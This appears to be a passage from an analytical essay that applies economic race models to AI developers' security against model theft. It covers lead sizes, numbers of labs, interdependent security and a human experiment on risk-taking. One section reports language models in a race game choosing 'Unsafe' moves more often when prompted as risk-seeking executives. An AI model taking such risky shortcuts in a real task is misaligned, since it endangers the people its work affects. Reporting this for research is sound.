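| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Nobody has measured μ for real developers, but data on leads allow a rough guess. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps an index of language model capability, which OpenAI's GPT-4 topped for about a year after March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

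In the model, the average lead is the spread of capability divided by *n* + 1. Suppose four developers compete and the average lead is three months, a generous figure because it is close to the longest lead in the data after GPT-4. The spread would then be about 15 months. μ would be 0.5 if full protection delayed a developer by 30 months, the kind of delay Karnofsky had in mind when he wrote of pausing for years to defend against states. It would be 3 if the delay were only five months.

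With *e* = 1 and public information, the leader's protection would average 0.1 when the delay is 30 months and about 0.52 when it is 5 months. These figures are only illustrative, because the time a released model spends at the top of an index isn't the same as a lead in capability, and the index can't rank unreleased models. But the calculation suggests that protection depends heavily on the delay, since even a very cautious leader can't take on years of delay and still finish first when its lead is only a few months.

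Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology largely determines μ, so people could do little to change it. They suggested favouring research approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. Developers probably have more control over μ when the precaution is security. How much protection slows a developer down depends partly on the design of its networks, buildings and approval procedures, which it can improve without changing how it builds AI. For instance, if the outer network in the draft SL5 standard works as intended, full protection will slow developers down less and μ will be higher.

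### Assumptions that affect the results

In *Superintelligence 28*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that such a simple race model can fit reality well and sees its main value in testing assumptions and inspiring richer models. He objects partly that safety and capability don't always conflict. If customers reward careful companies, for example, a developer may invest in safety out of self-interest. Security could also help a developer compete if business customers avoid companies that have had thefts. The model excludes these cases because, with a score of *c* − *s*, every unit of protection makes a developer slower.

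The basic model also assumes that the developer with the highest score always wins. In reality, luck plays a part, so a small gain in speed may not change who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are usually more dangerous when small differences in performance decide them. In the basic model, even the smallest difference decides the race, so the model probably exaggerates how much protection developers would give up.

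Three other assumptions matter even more for theft.

**Each developer chooses its protection once.** It can't start with weak protection and add more as its model becomes more valuable, or react when a rival catches up. Armstrong and colleagues mention a changing race as a possible refinement, and Roussel and colleagues list the same limitation for their own model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) removes this limitation for safety by letting two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race. When the firms are level, both pause unless their capability is too far above what safety research can handle, in which case both race. A model with a single choice can't produce that switch. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), however, each firm's division of effort stays constant over time.

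**Only the winner's protection counts.** In the baseline public-information case, the laggard has no protection, but this does no harm because it never uses its AI. Armstrong and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a careless developer whose AI causes a disaster first has, in effect, won the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it because real races often involve several risky tests. In the space race, for example, the United States failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 and succeeded two months later.

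In one version of the model, the loser's precautions make up as much as half of overall safety. Each developer then benefits less from its own precautions but gains as much speed as before by cutting them. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally and nobody knows any developer's capabilities, the formula implies that baseline protection falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and the probability of disaster rises to 3/4. The loser's precautions matter for security because a thief can steal from a developer that is behind as well as from the one in front.

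**A disaster leaves everyone with nothing.** All developers get 0, however far behind they were and whoever caused it. Bova and colleagues note that a disaster could have this effect without destroying the world, for example by leading governments to ban the technology. Roussel and colleagues let a disaster be worse than getting nothing. If everyone loses an additional *C* in a disaster, each cut in protection risks both the prize and that loss, so developers who know no capabilities choose protection of μ(1 + *C*)/(*en*). At the baseline, a *C* of 1 is enough to raise protection from 1/2 to its maximum of 1.

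Theft can also depart from the assumption in the other direction. If a rival steals the winner's model, the rival gains and the winner still has its own copy.

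## Do more competitors mean less security?

In the basic race model, more competitors usually mean less security. At the baseline, where μ and *e* are both 1, two developers who don't know any developer's capabilities each choose a protection of 0.5. With five developers, each chooses 0.2, and the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

A small cut in protection brings a developer the same gain however many rivals it has, but its expected loss from leaving the prize exposed shrinks with more rivals because it wins less often. With four rivals, it wins one race in five, compared with one in two against a single rival.

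When all capabilities are public, extra developers reduce protection by shrinking the lead, which is the gap between the top two developers. The capabilities of *n* developers split the range from 0 to μ into *n* + 1 gaps, with an average length of μ/(*n* + 1) each. At the baseline, the leader's protection equals its lead, which averages 1/3 with two developers and 1/6 with five.

| Developers | Protection when nobody knows any capabilities | Average lead, and leader's average protection, when everyone knows them all | Probability of disaster (none known / all known) |
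|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 50% / 67% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 67% / 75% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 80% / 83% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 90% / 91% |

A third developer lowers everyone's protection far more than a tenth does. When nobody knows any capabilities, the third lowers it by about 0.17 and the tenth by about 0.01. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging developers to merge was the most helpful way to reduce their number. By their formulas, a merger helps most when few developers are left, and merging two of ten would have little effect.

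These averages treat a new developer as a random draw from the same range as the others, but many real newcomers start far behind. Suppose capabilities are public and the top two developers have 0.8 and 0.5. Adding a newcomer with 0.2, or even dozens of them, changes nothing, because the leader only has to stay ahead of the second developer. Adding one with 0.7 cuts the lead, and therefore the leader's protection, from 0.3 to 0.1.

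### When more developers lower the risk

However, Armstrong and colleagues found that extra developers can make the race safer if each developer knows only its own capability and μ is large. For example, when μ is 4 and *e* is 0.5, the probability of disaster is about 4.7% with two developers and 4.0% with five.

Each developer still responds to the extra competition by protecting less. With one rival, it chooses full protection if its capability is at least 1.5, but with four rivals its capability must be at least 3. However, the winner is now the best of five, so it is usually very capable, and in this version of the model only weak developers take big risks. With five developers, the winner falls short of full protection in 24% of races, compared with 14% for two, but the average shortfall in those races is 1/6 rather than 1/3. Multiplying the share of races by the average shortfall gives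 the 4.0% for five developers and the 4.7% for two.

The exception depends on the number of developers, on their capabilities being private, and on the value of *e*. With the same μ and *e*, the risk is lowest with three or four developers, at about 3.1%, and reaches 12.5% with seven. If capabilities were public, going from two developers to five would raise the risk from 12% to 27%. If *e* were 1 instead of 0.5, adding even a third developer would make the private-information race more dangerous.

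A μ of 4 is also above the rough range of 0.5 to 3 for defending against states, so the exception probably doesn't apply to that defense. It more plausibly applies to a precaution that takes little time.

### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, built a model centred on the number of firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of arriving first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe, but delays arrival.

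When the same total resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also finds that more labs make each lab race harder, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given research effort doesn't depend on the number of labs.

This result is about safety, but the same shift would hurt security badly, because each lab has to pay for its own defences. Suppose an industry has 100 units of resources. If two labs have 50 each and put 60% into speed, each has 20 left for security. If five labs have 20 each and put 80% into speed, each has only 4 left. A secure data centre has large fixed costs, so 4 units might not be enough to build one.

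Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win.

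A made-up example shows how it can be rational for a firm to join a race to build AGI even if it wouldn't build AGI without rivals. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of going well, in which case the winner gains 10, and a 40% chance of going badly, in which case every firm loses 20. A firm with no rivals wouldn't build it, because its expected value would be 6 − 8 = −2. But if four others are already racing, a firm that stays out expects −8, while one that joins with a one-in-five chance of winning expects 1.2 − 8 = −6.8. It would stay out only if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe by more than about 5.5 percentage points.

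The example depends on the harm being shared. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) concludes that such a race can be halted only by making firms bear the losses from ruin themselves, and derives how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. Theft is already partly a private loss. A lab that never builds a frontier model has no weights to lose, so the risk of theft gives it some reason to stay out. The argument for joining anyway applies to the harm a stolen model does to everyone, for example by making cyberattacks easier.

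In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the critical market size and raises it when the number is above. According to the Harris School article, extra resources may improve safety in a market with few firms because firms can spend more on safety as well as capability.

If this carries over to security, a government grant for better defences could help when there are two or three labs and backfire when there are many. A lab that receives money for security can take what it would have spent on security and spend it on speed. The government could limit this by paying for something the lab wouldn't have bought, such as a shielded building, instead of giving it cash.

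Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that consolidation, limits on resources and ways for firms to commit to caution can each improve welfare in some circumstances. So can a cautious public project, even though it adds a competitor. According to the Harris School article, a government project that put safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more careful. The effect of a new developer therefore depends on its goals as well as on how many other developers there are.

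### Releasing too early or waiting for a rival

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines how firms decide when to release an AI system that may turn out to be unsafe. It compares two competing firms with two that coordinate to maximise their joint profit, so its results show the effect of competition but not the effect of adding more competitors.

The model has two periods. A firm can release its system in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. Releasing a system shows everyone whether it is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe system after the first period. If only one firm releases early and its system is safe, it keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

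Suppose a safe system earns 100 per period, an unsafe one costs 100, and the chance that it is unsafe is 55%. The two firms' systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and private tests are always accurate. Releasing early then loses 10 on average in the first period (45 − 55), and the firms would jointly do best by testing first. If both wait, each has a 45% chance of sharing a safe market and earning 50 in the second period, for an expected 22.5.

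Now suppose a firm that releases first keeps 80% of the market. If its rival waits, the firm expects −10 + 36 = 26 from releasing and 22.5 from waiting. If its rival releases, it expects 17.5 from releasing and 9 from waiting. Both firms therefore release early and get 17.5 each, less than the 22.5 each would get if both waited. This is another prisoner's dilemma, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

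If the first firm to release keeps only 70% of the market, releasing alone brings 21.5, so neither firm wants to go first. But a firm that expects its rival to release prefers to release too. There are then two equilibria, one where both firms wait and a worse one where both release, and fear of missing out can push them into the worse one. If the first firm keeps only 60%, both firms wait regardless of what they expect their rival to do.

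Competition can also cause too much delay. When private tests are unreliable and the systems are similar, a firm can let its rival release first and learn from the result. Suppose the chance that the systems are unsafe is 60%, tests catch an unsafe system three times in four, and the first firm to release keeps 60% of the market. If one firm released early, it would expect a payoff of 4 and its rival 16. If both wait, each expects about 7. Both therefore wait, although their combined payoff would be 20 instead of about 14 if one released early.

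Choi and colleagues modelled the release of products, but labs may face similar choices about security. A lab can start running a powerful model before its secure data centre is ready because it fears a rival will do so first. It can also put off building the data centre until another lab has tried the design and found its faults. The SL5 Task Force's mock data centres could reduce such delays, because all the labs can learn from them without one having to go first.

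### More labs to steal from

In the basic model, only the winner's protection counts, so extra developers matter only because they change how much protection everyone chooses. If models can be stolen, each extra developer is also another target. If each developer near the frontier has an independent 10% chance of losing its model, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two developers and 41% with five. The risk rises even if no developer lowers its protection in response.

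The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent. If a thief has the time and staff for only one attempt, with a 10% chance of success, the total risk stays at 10% however many labs there are. It also stays at 10% if all five labs depend on the same flawed software, but then a thief who finds the flaw can steal all five models at once. The true figure for five labs is probably between 10% and 41%. It should be nearer 41% when several states are each trying to steal a model and the labs have different weaknesses.

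Extra labs can also make each lab feel safer. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) discusses a burglar who picks one of *n* identical houses at random. A visible alarm makes a house safe and sends the burglar to another one. If a burglary costs 100 and no other house has an alarm, a household would pay up to 50 for one when there are two houses, but only 20 when there are five. If alarms cost 30, both households buy one when there are two, but none do when there are five. If some of the five install alarms anyway, the others become more likely targets and are willing to pay more.

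Labs differ from the houses in an important way, because a break-in at one lab can harm another.

### When one lab's weakness harms another

Kunreuther and Heal's main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it also carries bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and changed planes in Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport. An airline that pays for screening therefore still depends on other airlines' screening, which makes its own less valuable.

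One AI lab's security can also depend on another's. Two labs may know the same training method or use the same contractor. Suppose an unprotected lab has a 20% chance of a direct theft. Each lab also has a 20% chance of harm through the other lab if the other is unprotected. Either event causes a loss of 100, and suffering both adds no further loss. Protecting a lab prevents all direct thefts from it but doesn't reduce its risk of harm through the other lab.

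If the other lab is secure, protection prevents an expected loss of 20, so a lab would pay up to 20 for it. Protection is worth only 16 if the other lab isn't secure, because in a fifth of cases the lab would suffer the loss through the other lab anyway.

Now let protection cost 18. The table gives each lab's expected cost, with A's first and B's second, so lower numbers are better.

| | B is secure | B is not secure |
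|---|---|---|
| A is secure | 18, 18 | 38, 20 |
| A is not secure | 20, 38 | 36, 36 |

If B is secure, A's cost is 18 with protection and 20 without, so A protects itself. If B isn't secure, A's cost is 38 with protection and 36 without, so A doesn't protect itself. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both labs are secure and one in which neither is. Each lab's cost is twice as high in the second.

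A lab that is confident that its rival is secure wants to be secure too, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, so credible inspections might be enough to get both labs to buy protection. If protection cost 25 instead of 18, neither lab would buy it whatever the other did, even though both would be better off if they both had it. Inspections alone would then fail, and the labs would need a common rule.

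The number of labs matters a great deal if a breach at one can harm all the others. Kunreuther and Heal contrast airlines, where a bomb can explode only once, with computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the rest. Their formulas give the following limits with the same chances and losses as above.

| Number of labs | Most a lab would pay if all others are secure | If none are, and each breach can harm only one other lab | If none are, and each breach can harm every other lab |
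|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 20 | 16.3 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 16.3 | 2.7 |

When a breach can harm everyone, a lab with careless rivals gains less from protecting itself as the number of rivals grows, and the gain falls towards zero. If protection costs 18, it is still an equilibrium for every lab to protect itself, but that equilibrium becomes harder to reach when labs start out unprotected. To make protection worthwhile for a lab whose rivals have none, a government would have to fine unprotected labs just over 2 when there are two labs and almost 10 when there are five.

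Shared research secrets probably resemble the computer network, since a leak at one lab takes away the advantage of all of them. Model weights fit less well because each lab's weights are different, so a lab can still lose a great deal after a thief has taken a rival's model. If losses added up, protection would be worth 20 to a lab whatever its rivals did. The strength of the effect therefore depends on how much a second theft adds to the damage from the first.

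### The least careful lab

Shared secrets also fit the "weakest link" problem that Varian models in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), where a system's security depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. He compares it to a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point.

When a shared secret is only as safe as its least careful holder keeps it, nobody has a reason to make more effort than that holder, because the extra effort costs money and improves nothing. If one lab would choose a protection level of 0.8 and another only 0.3, the first will match the 0.3. Varian concludes that the participant who gains least from security relative to its cost determines how secure the secret is.

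Adding participants makes a weakest-link system less secure if their costs differ, because a larger group is more likely to include one for whom security is very expensive. For example, if the amount of protection each lab is willing to pay for is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the lowest of two averages 1/3 and the lowest of five averages 1/6. But Varian finds that if all participants are identical, their number makes no difference, because none is weaker than the others. So five similar, wealthy labs in a race might protect their shared secrets fairly well, but one poorly funded lab with the same knowledge could undo that.

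Varian also considers systems in which security depends on everyone's total effort. A larger and more varied group does better in these systems, because the participant with the most to gain for its money makes the effort and the others benefit for free. Research into better defences is a little like this, since every lab can use a secure chip or a good monitoring program that one lab designs and shares. Having more labs may therefore lead to better security tools but weaker protection for the secrets the labs have in common.

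### Fewer labs would concentrate the target and the power

Even if extra labs weaken security, merging them could make theft more likely, because every state that wanted a frontier model would target the one remaining lab. If five labs each have an independent 10% chance of theft, there is a 41% chance that at least one loses a model, so merging them lowers the chance of a theft only if the combined lab's own risk is below 41%. If a theft from the combined lab would do twice as much harm as the loss of one or more of the five labs' models, its risk must be below about 20% for the merger to reduce the expected damage.

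A merged lab may well manage that, since it could spend five security budgets on one set of defences and wouldn't have to hurry. But it would start with the staff of all five labs, and restricting what each of them knows would slow the work as much as before. A merger among American labs would also leave foreign competitors in the race. In the basic model with no information, going from five developers to four raises protection only from 0.2 to 0.25.

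Choi and colleagues warn of a "single point of failure". If banks, hospitals and security firms all rely on a few AI models, one flaw can disrupt them all at once. Theft makes this worse, because someone with a copy of the dominant model can search it for weaknesses in private and then use them against every organisation that depends on it.

A lab without rivals wouldn't necessarily be careful either. In Choi and colleagues' model, a monopolist releases its system at the right time only if it bears the right share of the harm. For example, if consumers gain as much from a safe system as the firm earns, the firm should be liable for half of the total harm. With less liability, it takes too much risk.

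The most serious objection to having only one frontier lab is that it could concentrate power. If AI becomes as capable as its developers expect, whoever controls that lab could have enormous influence over the economy and the government, with no rival able to check it. The basic race model leaves this out, because its payoffs cover only the developers' prize and the disaster. Someone who worries more about concentrated power than about theft could accept all of the model's results and still prefer five labs to one.

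A common rule could raise protection at five labs without merging any of them, but it would have to be demanding because a thief could still try all five. If two labs each face a 10% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 19%. To bring their combined risk down to that level, each of the five labs would have to cut its own risk to about 4%.

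## Does a bigger lead buy more security?

In the basic race model, a bigger lead increases the leader's security as long as all capabilities are public. The leader's protection is then Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 raises protection from 0.2 to 0.5.

Protection slows development, so the size of the lead determines how much protection the leader can maintain and still stay ahead. The limit depends on how much risk the laggard will accept to overtake. If *e* is 0.5, a lead of 0.2 supports a protection of 0.4, twice as much as before, because a laggard that minds losing less is less willing to give up its own protection to get ahead.

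Once the lead reaches *e*, the leader has full protection, and a larger lead adds no more. A lead also adds no protection if the leader doesn't know about it. At the baseline, a developer that knows only its own capability of 0.9 chooses protection of 0.45, whether its rival's capability is 0.8 or 0.1. If it knew that the rival's capability was 0.1, it could raise its protection to 0.8.

### When a laggard cuts corners

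In the basic model, everyone chooses once and the highest score always wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states over time. Each state can deploy a risky technology now or wait until it has learned how to make it safer, and a disaster harms both. The model covers risky technologies in general, with AI as one example, and its results are about safety.

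In one AI race model, a close race can be either safer or more dangerous than an uneven one. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't cut corners unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close to the leader's level, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk.

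A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why. A success is worth 1 to the state that achieves it and 1 − *e* to its rival, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If the laggard waits, the leader succeeds safely. If the laggard deploys a crude version now, it has a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise the leader wins.

When *e* is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.8 to the laggard and deploying is worth 0.78, so it waits. When *e* is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.5 and deploying is worth 0.6, so it deploys. If the laggard catches up and learns enough to cut the chance of disaster to 1%, while its chance of winning stays the same, it deploys in both cases.

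| Enmity | Risk of disaster from the laggard while it is behind | Risk after it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% |

A laggard that is much further behind may give up. If the crude version had only a 5% chance of winning, gambling would be worth 0.475 when *e* is 0.5, and the laggard would wait. So the most dangerous lead leaves a hostile rival behind but still able to win by taking a risk. But in the basic model, a longer lead never makes the race more dangerous, because the leader always keeps enough speed to make overtaking pointless.

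A lab might cut corners on security by training or running a powerful model on poorly protected computers because the secure ones aren't ready. A lab six weeks behind could see this as its only chance to get ahead, while a lab two years behind would gain little from it.

### Safer technology can raise the total risk

Stafford and colleagues also found that making the riskiest technologies safer can backfire when competitors aren't yet using them. A state that was avoiding a technology may start using it once it becomes somewhat safer. This effect, called risk compensation, can offset part of the safety improvement or even outweigh it.

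Suppose *e* is 0.5 and a developer can choose between two versions of a technology. The cautious version wins 40% of the time and causes a disaster 2% of the time, which makes it worth 0.69. The powerful version wins 60% of the time but causes a disaster 25% of the time, which makes it worth 0.675, so the developer chooses the cautious one. If researchers reduce the powerful version's risk to 15%, its value rises to 0.725 and the developer switches to it. The risk of disaster then rises from 2% to 15%. The research lowers the total risk only if it brings the powerful version's risk below 2%.

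A lab might similarly keep its best model in a weight enclave because a public service would be too easy to attack. If better monitoring halves the risk of theft from a public service, the lab may decide to launch one, and its weights could end up less safe than before. This matters less for labs that already offer their best models to the public, because better monitoring reduces a risk they are already taking.

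### Sharing knowledge in exchange for restraint

A leader could also try to persuade the laggard not to race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't building weapons with it.

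A leader that promised money could stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to resume the race. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard capable of racing again if the leader breaks the deal, so neither side has to rely on trust. The deal also doesn't require perfect monitoring.

When the rewards for winning are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is moderate. A plausible explanation is that a laggard far behind can't make a credible threat, so the leader has no reason to share anything, while one close behind has a good chance of winning and would want more than the leader can offer.

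Such a pact could give a leader time to work on security, but thieves could then steal each shared discovery from the laggard too, which may guard it less carefully. The leader would do better to share discoveries that are of little use to thieves, or to require the laggard to protect whatever it receives.

### An experiment on falling behind

All these models assume that a laggard calculates whether a gamble is worthwhile. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, 340 completed the experiment.

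Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and every later round.

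The player with the most steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10% and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The data did not support either of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had made in advance: that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would predict their choices.

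The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296. A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe would therefore choose it about 57% of the time if one step further behind.

The evidence for this effect is weak. Its *p*-value was 0.048, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the effect was no longer significant when the analysis excluded each player's first choice. The pattern reversed after a player's own Unsafe move, when players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Across all situations, position had no clear effect.

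The rival's last move mattered more. A player who had just played Safe and would otherwise have an even chance of choosing Unsafe would choose it about 65% of the time if the rival had just played Unsafe. So the experiment is stronger evidence that people copy a careless rival than that people who are behind take risks.

### When playing safe is an equilibrium

Fernández Domingos and Han also calculated the game's equilibria. If each player must play either Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round, the expected payoffs over an average race of nine rounds are as follows, where *p* is the maximum risk of a setback.

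| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − *p*) | 68 × (1 − *p*) |

Both players playing Safe is an equilibrium if 59 ≥ 121.6 × (1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least about 0.515. Both playing Unsafe is an equilibrium if 68 × (1 − *p*) ≥ 5.4, so *p* must be at most about 0.921. Both outcomes are equilibria between these thresholds, where the 60% and 90% groups fell.

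The thresholds change when players can react to each other. A player can then choose Unsafe once, copy its rival from the second round on, and beat an always-Safe rival by half a step with very little risk. So always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90%, the only equilibrium strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Against an Unsafe rival, this strategy leaves the player half a step behind, so it loses the prize but can't suffer a setback.

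This resembles theft in that thieves mostly want the leader's model. A developer just behind the leader may face much less risk, but it also doesn't win the prize.

### What the experiment can show about firms

The experiment shows that people often take risks in a race even when a setback could cost them everything they have earned, but it can't show how often an AI company would. A company has directors, investors and security staff who can disagree, and its decisions take months and cost far more than £2. In the game, a setback harmed only the player who took the risk, while a stolen model can harm people outside the race.

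Participants could also see their rival's choices and exact position in every round. Labs can see when a rival releases a model but usually not how well the rival protects its weights. A lab copying a rival would have to rely on rumours, leaks and published reports.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the human participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%), Claude Opus 5 (33%) and GPT-5.4-nano (54%) chose it less often, and the three Gemini models chose it more often (73% to 83%). Each model played in a fairly narrow range of ways, while the human players varied widely.

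In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When the prompt told it to be a risk-seeking executive, those rates were 63% and 50%. Pham and colleagues suggest that this reversal may occur because a player that often chooses Unsafe moves faster and is therefore more likely to be in front. Without that role in its prompt, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position.

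Pham and colleagues also checked whether a small model from another family, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. A plausible series of moves therefore isn't proof of a strategy, though the other models may not have had the same difficulty. Instructions about attitudes to risk also changed the models' choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results are therefore evidence of how these models respond to prompts, but very weak evidence of how a firm would behave.

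### How large are the leads between developers?

The lead between the top American developers is probably less than two months. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's capability index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 2-point gap is about seven weeks of progress. The uncertainty in each score is often several points, so the true gap could be zero. In November, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) listed both companies at 174 points.

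The lead also changes hands often. In July 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported 17 changes since February 2024, with the median model staying on top for about seven weeks. One reason may be that developers concentrate on their weaknesses. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that a developer's new models improve most where its previous ones lagged.

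The gap between American and Chinese developers is longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards and testing, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

More recent figures suggest a shorter gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models whose weights anyone can download with the best models whose weights companies keep private. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one was 177. Raschka used a different index from Epoch AI's, so the gap may not have narrowed as much as these figures suggest. The gap also varies by skill. In October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven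 months behind in hacking and other cyber skills.

All these figures compare released models, but labs often use a new model internally for some time before releasing it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that Astra had raised productivity so much before its release that the company moved some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux had an obvious reason to praise the product, but if his claim is even partly true, a lab can have a lead that doesn't appear in any index. Its rivals may have unreleased models too, so the lab itself may not know how far ahead it is.

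The time a leader could spend on security may be longer than its measured lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The lead is measured at the leader's speed, so a rival working half as fast would need twelve months to cover a six-month lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to limit AI development, finds that a follower closes the gap faster if it relies little on knowledge spreading from the leader.

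### How much protection would these leads support?

The formula Δ/*e* gives a rough level of protection for each of these leads, where Δ is the lead in months divided by the months of delay that full protection would cause. The table assumes that *e* is 1.

| Time the leader has to spare | Full protection causes a 5-month delay | 12-month delay | 30-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
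| 4 months | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 8 months | 1 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 12 months | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

A seven-week lead leaves time for little protection unless protection causes only a short delay. Even a one-year lead is too short for full protection if that would cause a delay of two and a half years. These numbers are only a guide, because in practice the delay rises steeply as protection gets close to full.

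A more distant rival can limit the leader more than the nearest one does. The published model gives every developer the same enmity, but an American lab may mind losing to another American lab less than a Chinese lab would. If each rival has its own enmity, *e*, the leader's limit is the lowest value of Δ/*e* among its rivals. Suppose full protection takes 12 months, an American rival is two months behind with an *e* of 0.3, and a Chinese rival is seven months behind with an *e* of 1. The American rival limits the leader's protection to about 0.56 and the Chinese rival to about 0.58, even though the leader's lead over the Chinese rival is more than three times as long.

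In this example, the leader would gain almost nothing if the American labs agreed to trust each other more, because the Chinese rival would still limit it to 0.58. Lengthening only the lead over China wouldn't help either.

### Why a laggard may spend little

The leader has the most to protect and the most room to spend on protecting it. It also attracts the most capable thieves, so it needs stronger defences than other developers to reach the same *s*. A laggard has less worth stealing. If its best model is more than about three months behind the frontier, a thief can probably download an equally good open-weight model, so the laggard has little commercial reason to spend much on protecting its weights. A developer that publishes its weights has no reason to guard them after release.

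This reasoning is weaker for research secrets. A developer that is behind overall may still know a valuable training method, and may know some of the same methods as the leader. The reasoning also doesn't apply to a developer only a few weeks behind, because its model is worth almost as much to a thief as the leader's.

A lab that is behind can also take the lead much faster than it can improve its security. The lead has changed about every seven weeks, while shielded buildings and secure chips take years to develop. A lab that spends less on security while it is behind may therefore still be poorly protected when it takes the lead.

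Because of the same uncertainty, even the leading lab may decide not to prepare security measures if it considers only its own position. When the best model usually stays on top for only a few weeks, no lab can be confident of having a comfortable lead by the time its measures are ready.

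## Does a bigger reward for winning lower security?

In most race models, a bigger reward lowers security if it widens the gap between winning and losing. If the winner's and losers' payoffs rise by the same proportion, the basic model predicts no change in security.

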